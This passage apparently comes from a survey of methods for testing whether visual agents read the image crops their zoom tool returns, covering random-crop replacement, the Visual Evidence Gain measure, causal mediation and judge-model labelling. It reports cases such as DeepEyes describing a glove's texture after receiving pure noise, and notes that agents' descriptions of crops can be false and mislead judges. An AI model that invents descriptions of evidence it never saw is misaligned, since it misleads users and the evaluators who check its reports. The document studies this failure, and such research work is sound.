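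The later calls are much more revealing. CodeV changed them in 44.5% of cases after a random crop, for instance by trying to crop again, so it must often have detected that a normal-looking image showed the wrong thing. Pixel Reasoner changed its calls about three times as often after a mask or noise as after a random crop, so it seems to detect a masked or noisy image more readily than a crop of the wrong area. DeepEyes almost never changed its calls.

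Changes in reasoning are weaker evidence because a model can reword a thought without changing its meaning. CodeV's answers often stayed the same because it stopped relying on the tool and reasoned in text or answered directly.

Answers can also change without lowering accuracy. DeepEyes changed about 5% of its answers when it received random crops, but its accuracy stayed almost the same in the test by Wang and colleagues. Some of the changed answers probably went from wrong to right.

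### Six agents with random crops

Wang and colleagues ran the whole-run test on the six agents and five benchmarks from their tool-free comparison. They allowed at most 12 calls per question and counted a run as wrong if it went past the limit without an answer. The table gives accuracy on V*, the range of changes on the other four benchmarks, and the share of V* runs with random crops that reached the limit.

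| Agent | V*, real crops | V*, random crops | Change on V* | Change on other benchmarks | Reached call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 | +0.5 | −1.6 to +1.3 | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 82.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 to +1.1 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 | 82.7 | −2.1 | −15.1 to −2.1 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 38.2 | −48.2 | −36.9 to −14.7 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 | −60.7 | −38.5 to −21.3 | 59.2% |
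| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | −64.2 | −57.4 to −50.4 | 84.8% |

DeepEyes and Thyme have similar scores for different reasons. Thyme again called its tool too rarely, about once for every ten questions on V*, for the test to show whether it reads the returned images. DeepEyes called its tool regularly, but its score did not fall when the returned images were replaced.

One of its runs, on a question about what a glove was made of, shows how this can happen. DeepEyes wrote that rubber was likely and that it would zoom in to confirm. It received pure noise, then wrote that the glove was "indeed" flexible, with a smooth texture, and answered rubber. That description can't have come from the noise, though it could have come from the original photograph.

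Pixel Reasoner's crops clearly matter on one benchmark, MME-RealWorld-Lite, where it scored 64.4% with real crops, 54.4% with no tool and 49.3% with random crops. Random crops therefore left it about five points worse off than having no tool.

### Running out of calls

Losing useful crops explains little of Mini-o3's 64.2-point fall, because real crops add only 5.5 points to its tool-free score on V*. Most of the fall must come from how the model responds to bad crops.

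Mini-o3 mainly responds by trying again. In the glove example, it received a random crop, wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, and chose a new box, which returned another random crop. Its average number of calls per question on V* rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and the average for both Qwen3-VL models rose from 1.1 to 6.5. These retries are good evidence that the agents look at the returned images. But they also lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to visual evidence, because a run that ends without an answer counts as wrong.

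To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues repeated the random-crop test on V*, but when a run reached the limit, they told the model that it could make no more calls and had to answer immediately. The tool-free scores from their earlier comparison are a useful reference.

| Agent | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | No tool | Share of the fall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
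| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 82.3 | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 84.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 82.0 | 65% |

Missing answers therefore explain about two thirds of the fall for the Qwen models but only a fifth for Mini-o3. Chance variation can't account for the falls. Mini-o3 scored 22.5% and 24.6% in two more random-crop runs without the forced answer, and the Qwen models stayed below 47% in every run.

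Wang and colleagues say the remaining drop is consistent with a loss of useful evidence, but that other reactions may contribute. The tool-free scores suggest that these other reactions matter a lot. Even with forced answers, the Qwen models scored 11 to 12 points lower than they did with no crops at all, so the random crops must have interfered with their answers. Mini-o3's forced score of 36.6% is about what a model can get without the picture. When Chen and colleagues gave nine other models only the text of the V* questions, they scored 32% to 46%. Mini-o3 apparently makes little use of the original picture after a dozen irrelevant crops, even though the picture is still in its context.

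### When noticing the fault limits the damage

The size of the drop also depends on what an agent does after it detects a bad image. These are the V* scores of the same three agents with different substitute images. The share of runs that reached the call limit is in brackets.

| Agent | Random crop | Noise | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 23.6 (84.8%) | 20.4 (78.1%) | 13.6 (84.8%) |
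| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.4 (59.2%) | 28.8 (64.4%) | 61.8 (26.2%) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.2 (50.3%) | 48.7 (38.7%) | 53.9 (37.7%) |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored twice as high with black images as with random crops. It can reject a black image and fall back on the original photograph, as its apology in the glove example showed, so its score dropped less partly because it read the returned image correctly. Much of the larger drop with random crops comes from runs in which it kept calling the tool for a better crop.

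Wang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models detect corrupted images unless the images look plausible. This doesn't fully explain the results, because noise looks nothing like a plausible crop but hurt Qwen3-VL-8B as much as plausible images did. Perhaps the model treats a black image as a sign that the tool is broken, and noise as a bad crop that another attempt might fix. Mini-o3 did worst with black images, so an obvious fault doesn't lead every agent to stop using the tool.

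The number of tool calls, the share of runs without an answer, and a sample of the reasoning help distinguish an agent that ignores the returned images from one that rejects them and recovers.

### Allowing only one call

Another way to prevent endless retries is to give the agent a single call. In *Reframe*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a well-aimed crop request into each V* run themselves, so an agent's poor aim could not affect the result. The tool returned the true target region, a random crop or a plain grey image, and the agent then had to answer without further calls.

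They summarised the results in a dependence score:

D = 100 × (G − U) / (100 − U)

where G is the accuracy with the true region and U is the average accuracy with the random and grey images. The score is the percentage of errors made with useless images that the true region corrects. For DeepEyes, G is 84.82 and U is 81.15, which gives 100 × 3.67/18.85, or about 19.

| Agent | No tool | True region | Random crop | Grey image | Dependence score |
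|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 81.2 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 19 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 75.4 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 23 |
| Thyme | 79.1 | 86.9 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 34 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 42 |
| Reframe | 87.4 | 96.9 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 76 |

Thyme showed almost no effect in the whole-run test, but in this test it scored about seven points higher with the true region than with useless images. It can evidently use a good crop but rarely requests one. Even DeepEyes answered seven more questions correctly with the true region.

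Reframe, which Yuan and colleagues trained to depend on its crops, has by far the highest score. But its accuracy rose by only 9.7 points between useless and useful images, slightly less than DeepEyesV2's 10.2. Its score is higher because it made about half as many errors with useless images, so a similar gain corrected a larger share of them. The formula accounts for a strong model having less room to improve, but it also makes the score sensitive to a few questions. One more correct answer with the true region would raise Reframe's score by four points.

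Retries can still affect these results. For the four agents from other groups, Yuan and colleagues counted a response as invalid if it attempted another tool call, even if it also contained an answer. An agent that sensibly asked for a replacement for a grey image would therefore get no credit, and its dependence score would rise.

### Closed models and harder pictures

As with altered text, these tests work on a closed model only if the tester controls what its tool returns. Chen and colleagues could test closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the models sent their crop requests to the researchers' own software. Wang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's older o3 and o4-mini this way because outsiders cannot alter those models' intermediate images. When a company runs the tool inside its own service, only the company can replace the output. Results from a tester's crop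 tool may not apply to a built-in one, since the developer may have trained the model to use the built-in tool.

Chen and colleagues gave nine models a black image in place of every crop and allowed up to 100 calls per question. On V*, the models still scored 76% to 87%, compared with 92% to 97% with real crops. On the harder VisualNeedle questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 56.0% to 12.0%. Answers are much easier to find in the original V* pictures, so the same model can look fairly independent of its crops on V* and almost completely dependent on them on VisualNeedle.

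Harder pictures don't necessarily make the test more informative for every agent. DeepEyes scored 9.0% on VisualNeedle without its tool and only 7.7% with it, so replacing its crops could hardly lower the second score, whether or not it read them.

Some results on HR-Bench suggest that models' accuracy can fall sharply even with a large call budget. Three models, Qwen3.5-Plus, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 84% to 91% with real crops but 35% to 39% with black ones. All three scored higher, 40% to 48%, when given only the question text. Losing the crops can't explain why they did worse than with text alone, because they still had the full image in the black-crop runs.

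## Tests that replace one returned image

When a tester replaces every crop in a run, the agent's score reflects its retries as well as the missing evidence. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a second test that replaces one crop and immediately measures how the swap changes the model's preference for the correct answer.

### Two paths from a call to an answer

The test starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first can influence the second. In a run with one call, the image I and question Q influence the tool call T, the image and call determine the observation O, and all four can influence the answer Y. The answer can therefore arise in three ways.

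| Path | Example with the invoice |
|---|---|
| (I, Q) → Y | The agent reads the total in the original photograph |
| T → O → Y | The agent reads the total in the enlarged crop |
| T → Y | Making the call changes the agent's answer or its confidence, whatever the crop shows |

The test is meant to separate the last two. DeepEyes seemed to follow the path straight from call to answer when it received pure noise and wrote that the glove was "indeed" flexible. A model may treat the fact that it checked as confirmation. The text around the call can also help. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, adding this text to the image raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 73.5% to 79.4%.

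### Mediation

In statistics, a mediator is something through which a cause produces part of its effect. Here the mediator is the observation. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To measure how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin. Pearl calls this change the natural indirect effect.

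The comparison also works the other way round, with every patient taking the drug and only the aspirin changing. This is the main definition in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023):

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

E is an average over patients and Y is the outcome. The first 1 in each bracket means the patient takes the drug. M(1) is the amount of aspirin the patient takes with the drug, and M(0) is the amount they would take without it.

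The test by Wang and colleagues has the same form. The tool call stays in place, as the drug does, and only the observation changes. Unlike in the drug case, there is no natural M(0), because an agent that makes no call gets no observation. The test uses a crop from a random part of the picture instead, so it compares the requested crop with a different crop rather than with no crop.

Pearl points out that measuring a natural effect requires observing the same patient with and without the treatment, which is rarely possible. This is easy with a language model, because the tester can save the context just before the tool returns an image and continue from that point with as many different images as needed.

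### Visual Evidence Gain

The main version of the test needs multiple-choice questions. At a chosen point, the tester interrupts the run, adds the marker that normally opens the agent's final answer, and reads the score z that the model gives each option letter as its next token. These scores become probabilities that add up to 1:

P(y | C) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k), summed over the options k

C is the context up to that point. The probability gap is

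g(C) = P(correct option | C) − P(strongest wrong option | C)

The score is close to 1 if the model gives nearly all the probability to the correct option, 0 if the correct option is tied with the most probable wrong one, and close to −1 if the model gives nearly all the probability to a wrong option.

For each call, Wang and colleagues measure the gap before the call (g₀), after the real crop (g_real) and after a substitute crop of the same size (g_sub). The two later readings follow exactly the same reasoning and the same call. To reduce the influence of chance, the researchers average the results from three substitutes. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the gain with the real crop minus the gain with the substitute:

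VEG = (g_real − g₀) − (g_sub − g₀) = g_real − g_sub

The first reading cancels out, and so does any boost from making the call, as long as that boost is the same with either crop.

Suppose the invoice question has four options, and the substitute crop shows the supplier's address. The model might give these probabilities:

| | Before the call | After the real crop | After the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
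| 418.20 (correct) | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 481.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 48.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 814.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Probability gap | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The real crop widens the gap by 0.65, but the supplier's address, which can't help with the question, widens it by 0.15. The VEG is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50.

### Results for three agents

Wang and colleagues measured VEG for three agents on V*. The first three columns are averages over all calls. The last two give the percentages of calls with a very small VEG and with a fairly large VEG, whether positive or negative.

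| Agent | Gain with real crop | Gain with substitute | VEG | VEG within 0.01 of zero | VEG beyond 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 13% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 29% |

DeepEyes shows the largest gain from before the call to after it, but an irrelevant crop gives it 87% of the same gain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an irrelevant crop changes almost nothing on average, so nearly all of its gain depends on what the real crop shows. A test that measured only the change from before to after the call would miss this difference.

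Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from an irrelevant crop to the call itself. Part of the gain may also come from the first reading, which forces an answer just when the agent has decided to look more closely. If being forced to answer then makes the model unusually unsure, its confidence will rise afterwards whatever the crop shows. *When Should a VLM Look?* acknowledges this problem in its own before-and-after measure. VEG avoids the problem because the first reading cancels out.

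A positive VEG means that the real crop moved the model towards the correct option, compared with the substitute, and a negative VEG means that it moved the model away. Either sign is evidence that the crop influenced the model. Qwen3-VL-8B's calls averaged a VEG of +0.28 in runs that ended with a correct answer and −0.20 in runs that ended with a wrong one, so an average over all calls can hide strong effects in both directions. With DeepEyes, 81% of calls had almost no effect either way, so its average wasn't hiding strong effects.

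Mini-o3's average is low partly because its later calls help less. Its mean VEG is 0.104 on the first call, 0.070 on the second, 0.032 on the third and 0.011 from the fourth onwards. The overall averages varied little across four runs with different random choices, with a standard deviation of 0.004 for Mini-o3 and 0.018 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

*When Should a VLM Look?* reports a similar test with a stricter criterion. A call passes only if the real crop raises the probability of the correct option by more than 0.05 compared both with random crops and with answering immediately. On V*, 87.4% of DeepEyes's calls failed, compared with 40.7% of Mini-o3's. DeepEyes again does far worse, although some of its failed calls may have returned crops that it used but didn't need. Mini-o3 does better here than its average VEG suggests, perhaps because the two studies prompt for the early answer differently.

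### When the model is already sure

Wang and colleagues count a call as saturated if the probability gap before it is above 0.95, because even a perfect crop could then widen the gap by less than 0.05.

| Agent | Saturated calls | Mean VEG, saturated | Mean VEG, other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 37% | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 21% | about 0 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64% | about 0 | 0.55 |

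Qwen3-VL-8B's overall average of 0.198 combines two kinds of call. Its crops have a large effect when the model is uncertain, but it makes most of its calls when the correct answer already leads by a wide margin. This saturation explains DeepEyes's low average much less well, because about 72 of DeepEyes's 98 unsaturated first calls had a VEG within 0.01 of zero.

Saturation limits how much the real crop can raise a model's confidence in the correct answer, but a substitute can still lower it. In a question about the colour of a shovel from *When Should a VLM Look?*, the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.97 both before the call and after the real crop, but only 0.76 on average after random crops. A model whose confidence drops in this way has evidently processed the substitute to some extent.

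### Sorting runs into four groups

VEG describes single calls. To describe whole runs, Wang and colleagues sort them with a fixed rule, applied in this order:

1. If the agent never calls the tool, the run goes into the "no call" group.
2. If the gap is above 0.95 before the first call, or no call in the run has a VEG of at least 0.01, the label is "calling without looking".
3. If the agent makes another call after the gap has risen above 0.95, or reaches the limit of 12 calls, the label is "looking without planning".
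4. All other runs are "calibrated".

These are the percentages of V* runs in each group:

| Agent | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 |

DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same share of runs classed as "calling without looking", but for different reasons. The per-call figures are enough to count how many of the 191 runs meet each half of the second condition.

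| Agent | Already sure before the first call | Not sure, but no crop helped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 56 | 83 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 125 | 10 |
| Mini-o3 | 39 | 27 |

Almost all of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs fall in this group because the model was already confident in the correct answer. They show that it made unnecessary calls, but not that it ignored the returned crops, since it may have used them to confirm its answer. The evidence against DeepEyes is much stronger, because in 83 runs it still had room to improve and no crop helped.

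The label is also misleading for some of the other runs. The rule checks whether any crop moved the model towards the correct answer, so this group also includes runs in which every crop moved the model strongly towards a wrong one. This does happen, since in the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B answered incorrectly, the highest VEG in each run averaged −0.43. A model that changes its answer because it misreads a crop has a different fault from one that ignores the crop, so a test of whether models read the crops should count these runs separately.

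Wang and colleagues checked the groups against the agents' written reasoning. In about 58% of the runs labelled "calling without looking", the final answer already appeared in the reasoning before the call, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs. This supports the idea that many of the calls were unnecessary, but an agent using the call to double-check its answer would produce the same pattern.

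A single call with a VEG of only 0.01 can be enough for the "calibrated" label, so agents that make more calls have more chances to pass by luck. *When Should a VLM Look?* chose its threshold by treating random crops as the real crop and counting how often they passed. The lowest threshold that kept these false passes below 3% was 0.05. When Wang and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, Mini-o3's calibrated share fell from 45.0% to 39.3%, and the other agents' shares fell by about one percentage point or less.

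The saturation threshold matters more. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 increased Mini-o3's calibrated share from 33.0% to 52.4%, so the 45.0% figure depends a lot on this choice. DeepEyes's share of "calling without looking" stayed between 71.7% and 73.8% whichever threshold the researchers varied. On a second benchmark, HR-Bench-4K, that share was 85.6%, while Mini-o3 was calibrated in 42.8% of runs and Qwen3-VL-8B in 10.1%.

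### Where the accuracy gain comes from

The groups also make it possible to split up the accuracy that each agent gains from having its tool. The total gain is the sum, over the four groups, of

share of runs in the group × average difference between accuracy with and without the tool in that group

For example, 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs are calibrated, and the tool raises accuracy on those questions by 36.2 points. The group therefore contributes 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. These are the contributions on V* in percentage points (rounding means that some rows don't add up exactly):

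| Agent | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.2 | +2.0 | −0.9 | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +7.6 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | −0.3 | +1.9 | +0.6 | +3.3 | +5.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a minority of runs produce most of the benefit, which makes the agents seem better at using their tools than they generally are. On HR-Bench-4K, calibrated runs also contributed 4.4 points of Qwen3-VL-8B's 5.0-point gain and 3.4 points of Mini-o3's 4.8-point gain.

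However, the sorting rule partly guarantees this result. It uses the answer key to count a run as calibrated only if the model was not already sure of the correct answer and a crop moved it towards that answer. The first condition selects many questions that the tool-free run is likely to get wrong, and the second selects runs that are more likely to end correctly. Almost any agent that sometimes reads its crops should therefore show a large gain in this group, so the split is weaker evidence about cause and effect than the VEG measurements.

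The smaller figures are also uncertain. DeepEyes's calibrated contribution of 0.5 points comes from a single question. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-4B each gained about two points from runs in which the crops did nothing useful, according to the rule. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tool-free answers coming from separate runs. If so, similar differences between runs could account for a good part of Mini-o3's 3.3 points.

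### How much the substitute matters

A random crop may contain the answer by chance, as Chen and colleagues showed with whole-run replacement, and VEG would then be too low. On V*, this risk depends mainly on the size of the crop. Two thirds of the targets cover less than 0.11% of the picture, so a small random crop will usually miss them, but a crop that covers half the picture will often include them.

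VEG can also err in the opposite direction, overstating the value of the real crop when the substitute looks wrong. If the agent asks for a glove and receives a piece of pavement, the mismatch may make it less sure of an answer it could have read from the original picture. The drop in confidence then counts as a benefit of the real crop. Such confusion can't have been common for Qwen3-VL-8B when it was already sure, because its average VEG on those calls was about zero.

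*When Should a VLM Look?* measured how much the choice of substitute image matters by rescoring one agent's V* calls with different substitutes. With random crops, 15.1% of calls counted as having used the returned image, compared with 13.7% with plain grey images. These totals are close, but the two versions gave different results for 10% of all calls, and only about 62% of the calls that passed with random crops also passed with grey images. An average over many calls is therefore much more reliable than the result for a single call. Using one random crop instead of three made less difference, and about 87% of the calls that had passed still did.

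A tester can also control how far the substitute is from the real crop. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) describes a training method that chooses a second box that overlaps the first by a set amount. For the invoice, a crop that just misses the total would look like a natural mistake and be a harder test than a crop of the supplier's logo.

### Forcing an early answer

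The test stops the agent as soon as the crop arrives, so it can't show what the agent would have done next. When every crop in a run was random, Qwen3-VL-8B repeatedly requested better ones. When the tester forced an immediate answer after a single random crop, its average probability gap hardly changed. The model may well have detected that the crop was wrong, but the test gave it no chance to respond.

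Forcing an answer also leaves the model no time to reason about the image. This matters for questions that require counting objects or comparing two details, because the crop might influence the answer only after some reasoning. Studies of text-only models suggest that the problem depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), forced answers to easier questions were highly accurate from the start of the model's reasoning, while harder questions needed the later steps. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a model's forced answer to a forecasting question matched its most common freely reasoned answer 67% of the time.

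A related objection is that the probabilities of the option letters may not match what a model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found large mismatches in instruction-tuned models between the probabilities of a reply's first word and the full reply. Wang and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem because it adds the marker that normally comes just before the agent's option letter. But it adds the marker straight after an image, where the agent would normally write some reasoning first.

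*When Should a VLM Look?* checked the probabilities against actual answers. It took 1,835 calls by seven agents on V*, replaced each crop with three random ones in turn, and recorded how often the agent's answer changed. The calls fall into four kinds, based on whether the crop had done better than random crops (the agent "used" it) and whether it had done better than answering at once (the agent "needed" it).

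| Kind of call | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Needed and used | 33.3% |
| Used but not needed | 17.1% |
| Needed but not used | 2.2% |
| Neither | 2.0% |

The probabilities predict which crops affect the answer. But two thirds of answers stayed the same when the agent lost a crop it had needed and used, so a test that counted only changed answers would miss most of these cases.

*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* avoids the forced answer by scoring everything the model wrote after the real crop. If p is the probability of that text after the real crop and p′ its probability after the substitute, the score is

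r = log[2p / (p + p′)]

The score is zero if the crop makes no difference, and approaches log 2, or about 0.69, if the text is far more probable after the real crop. However, the text may describe the crop. If the agent wrote "the receipt shows a total of 418.20", that sentence will be improbable after a picture of the address, even if the agent would have given the same final answer. The score is therefore stronger evidence that the crop influenced the reasoning than that it influenced the answer.

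All of these measures except the check on changed answers need token probabilities, which o3 and o4-mini don't return, though some other closed models do. *When Should a VLM Look?* obtained option probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which it used as an independent judge of whether other agents' crops were informative. In principle, a tester could measure VEG for an agent built on such a model by running the crop tool outside the model provider's service.

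### Questions without options

Many questions have no list of options, so there is no strongest wrong answer to compare with. For these, Wang and colleagues replace the probability gap with the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens:

g_open(C) = (1/L) × Σ log P(yₜ | C, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the L tokens of the answer

Dividing by L stops long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. The gain is again the score after the real crop minus the score after the substitute. A gain of 0.1 means each token of the correct answer became about 10% more probable on average, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

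The researchers tried this on VisualProbe. They report medians because a few calls had extreme values.

| Agent | Runs with a correct answer | Runs with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | +0.001 | −0.033 |
| Mini-o3 | +0.012 | −0.165 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.017 | −0.416 |

The agents rank in a similar order to that on V*, but the positive effects are tiny. The clearest result is that Qwen3-VL-8B's crops often hurt in runs it got wrong. The median effect in those runs corresponds to each correct token becoming about a third less probable. Individual calls also vary widely. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, the threshold for open questions had to be 0.44 to keep false passes by random crops below 3%, so Wang and colleagues don't use their thresholds or their four groups for open questions.

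### Substitutes for other tools

Wang and colleagues tested only crop-and-zoom, but they suggest substitutes for other tools:

| Tool | Real observation | Suggested substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Text reader | Text from the requested area | Text from another area, or an empty result |
| Object locator | A box around the object | A shifted or random box |
| Video frame selector | The chosen frame | A frame from another time, or an irrelevant one |

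None of these is as closely matched as two crops of the same size from the same picture. An empty result may look like a broken tool, and a slightly shifted box may still contain most of the object. Neighbouring video frames can be almost identical, and swapping them would then have no effect even on an agent that read both.

The supplier's address would be an obvious mistake for the invoice agent's text reader to return, because the agent expects a number. The price of a single item on the same invoice would be a better substitute. It has the right form and appears in the photograph, so the agent can reject it only by working out what the number refers to.

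## Scoring recorded runs for signs of tool use

All of the tests so far change the prompt, the tool or what the tool returns. A tester can also change nothing and look for signs of tool use in the record of a normal run. This takes little work, and some versions work even on logs from agents that the tester can't rerun. But a record shows only how the agent behaved with the observation it got, not how it would have behaved with a different one.

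### Checking whether a crop shows the object

A simple check is whether the agent cropped the relevant part of the image. Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge crops from unaltered runs on V*. GPT-4o saw the question and one crop at a time, and decided whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned or implied. A run passed if at least one of its crops met this test. Among runs that ended with a correct answer, 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's passed.

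The rule is lenient. A question about whether a dog is to the left of a car involves two objects, but a crop of the dog alone would pass. A crop of half the picture could also pass if the object was still easy to see.

The judge can also be too strict. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to judge its own crops and had to teach it not to reject accurate crops of tiny objects for being blurry, since the blur can come from the original photograph. Such errors may explain part of the decline on HR-Bench's larger images. The table gives the percentage of all questions that each agent answered correctly with at least one passing crop.

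| Agent | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 68.0 | 33.5 | 13.3 |
| DeepEyes | 49.7 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 34.1 | 20.1 | 7.6 |
| Thyme | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of finding small details in large images. All four agents still answered about 70% of the HR-Bench 8K questions correctly, so more than 80% of their correct answers there came without a passing crop. CodeV leads partly because another judge model rewarded it for much the same thing during training.

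These percentages depend heavily on which runs the tester counts. Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, receives a crop in 50 of those 80 runs, and gets a passing crop in 40. Its score is 40% of all questions, 50% of correct answers, or 80% of correct answers that involved a crop. Thyme's scores are low mainly because it rarely calls its tool. *FaithEyes* uses the last definition, but its own agent discards crops it judges unhelpful, so a run whose only crop was bad can drop out of the count. The researchers therefore also scored the agent with the discarded crops included.

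### Why a good crop is weak evidence

Failing this check is more informative than passing it. If none of the crops shows the object, the model almost certainly reached a correct answer some other way, such as by using the original photograph or guessing. If the judge is right, more than two fifths of DeepEyes's correct answers on V* fail the check.

An agent may ignore a crop even when it shows the object, so Hou and colleagues also ran their replacement test. DeepEyes answered about half of the V* questions correctly with a passing crop, but replacing its crops with random ones changed its answer on only 5.2% of questions. Even if all of those changes happened in runs with a passing crop, DeepEyes gave the same answer without that crop about nine times out of ten. It may have read some of those crops and already been sure of the answer, but the crop check would have counted all of these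 runs as tool use.

### Labelling what each call contributed

A judge model that reads the whole run can look for signs that the agent used the tool's output. Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-30B label about 29,000 runs in which DeepEyesV2 or Thyme called a tool. The three labels recorded whether the output added new information, whether it was correct, and whether the agent used it properly. A fixed rule then turned the labels into a role.

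| Role | Tool's output | What the agent did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine contribution | New and correct | Used it correctly |
| Redundant confirmation | At least partly correct, but not new | Used or ignored it |
| Failed or non-contributory | Wrong or unusable | Used or ignored it |
| Misuse and other | Any | Misinterpreted it, or ignored new information |

For DeepEyesV2, combining the results of the individual benchmarks gives these percentages of runs with a tool call:

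| Task | Genuine contribution | Redundant confirmation | Failed | Misuse and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world images | 7 | 22 | 64 | 7 |
| Printed text | 6 | 64 | 28 | 2 |
| Charts | 16 | 57 | 27 | 1 |
| Mathematics and logic | 40 | 48 | 8 | 4 |

The roles describe how useful a call was, not whether the agent read the result. An agent that checks its answer against a crop and one that never looks at the crop can both count as "redundant confirmation". The judge also separately labels how the agent used the output, which would be more relevant here, but the published results give only the combined roles.

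Some of the labels are also hard to believe. The judge classed all 31 of Thyme's V* runs with a tool call as genuine contributions, although nine ended with a wrong answer and only one corrected a mistake that Thyme made without tools. On TreeBench, the judge classed only 3.2% of DeepEyesV2's runs as genuine contributions, but the model's answers went from wrong to right on 19.3% of the questions when it had tools. Many of those answers may have changed for unrelated reasons, or the judge may have missed useful calls. The judge's prompt has a place for the run's text but not its images, so unless the researchers attached the images separately, the judge had to work out what a crop showed from the agent's description.

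An agent's description of its crop can be false. DeepEyes, for example, described a glove after receiving pure noise, and a judge given only this text could easily conclude that the agent had used its crop. Written doubts about a tool's output can also mislead a judge, since Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes state the correct value and still answer with the tool's false one.

Guo and colleagues manually checked a random 40% of the labelled runs. They report broad agreement with the judge on the main roles but give no agreement rate. Most disagreements involved outputs that were partly useful, or runs where it was hard to tell whether the answer depended on the output. Those unclear runs matter most when testing whether an agent reads tool outputs.

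Ma and colleagues counted a crop as helpful only if both Gemini 3 Pro and their human reviewers labelled it helpful, which protects against one careless reviewer. But both used the same instructions, which included the correct answer and the agent's full response, so a convincing explanation from the agent could have biased both sets of labels.

### Genuine contributions to problems already solved

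Guo and colleagues report that 59.7% of DeepEyesV2's "genuine contributions" and 79.4% of Thyme's were on problems that the same agent also solved without tools.

For comparison, the tool-free runs solved 61.7% of all the problems on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, and 75.3% of those on which Thyme did. The label therefore hardly distinguishes problems that required the tool from those that didn't. It might still identify runs in which the agent read the output, since agents can rely on a tool's result even when they could have solved the problem without it, as Qwen3-4B did with its calculator.

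### Asking for an answer before and after each call

A tester can avoid relying on a judge by asking the agent for its answer just before and just after each tool call. Liu and colleagues did this while developing ToolGate, a program that predicts which of an agent's proposed calls are worth executing. They did not fine-tune their agent, Qwen3-VL-30B, but prompted it to use six tools, including a text reader and an object detector. Each time, they asked for a single option letter based on everything the agent had seen so far, and recorded the most probable letter. They kept these questions out of the run so that they didn't affect the agent's later behaviour.

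Across 15,782 calls on five benchmarks, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9% did the reverse. The other 78.3% made no immediate difference.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the agent read the observation. Unlike the single-image test, this one has no substitute observation, so it can't separate the effect of the tool's output from the effect of calling the tool. Unchanged answers are ambiguous too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses results that become useful only several steps later.

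### Trusting a wrong result

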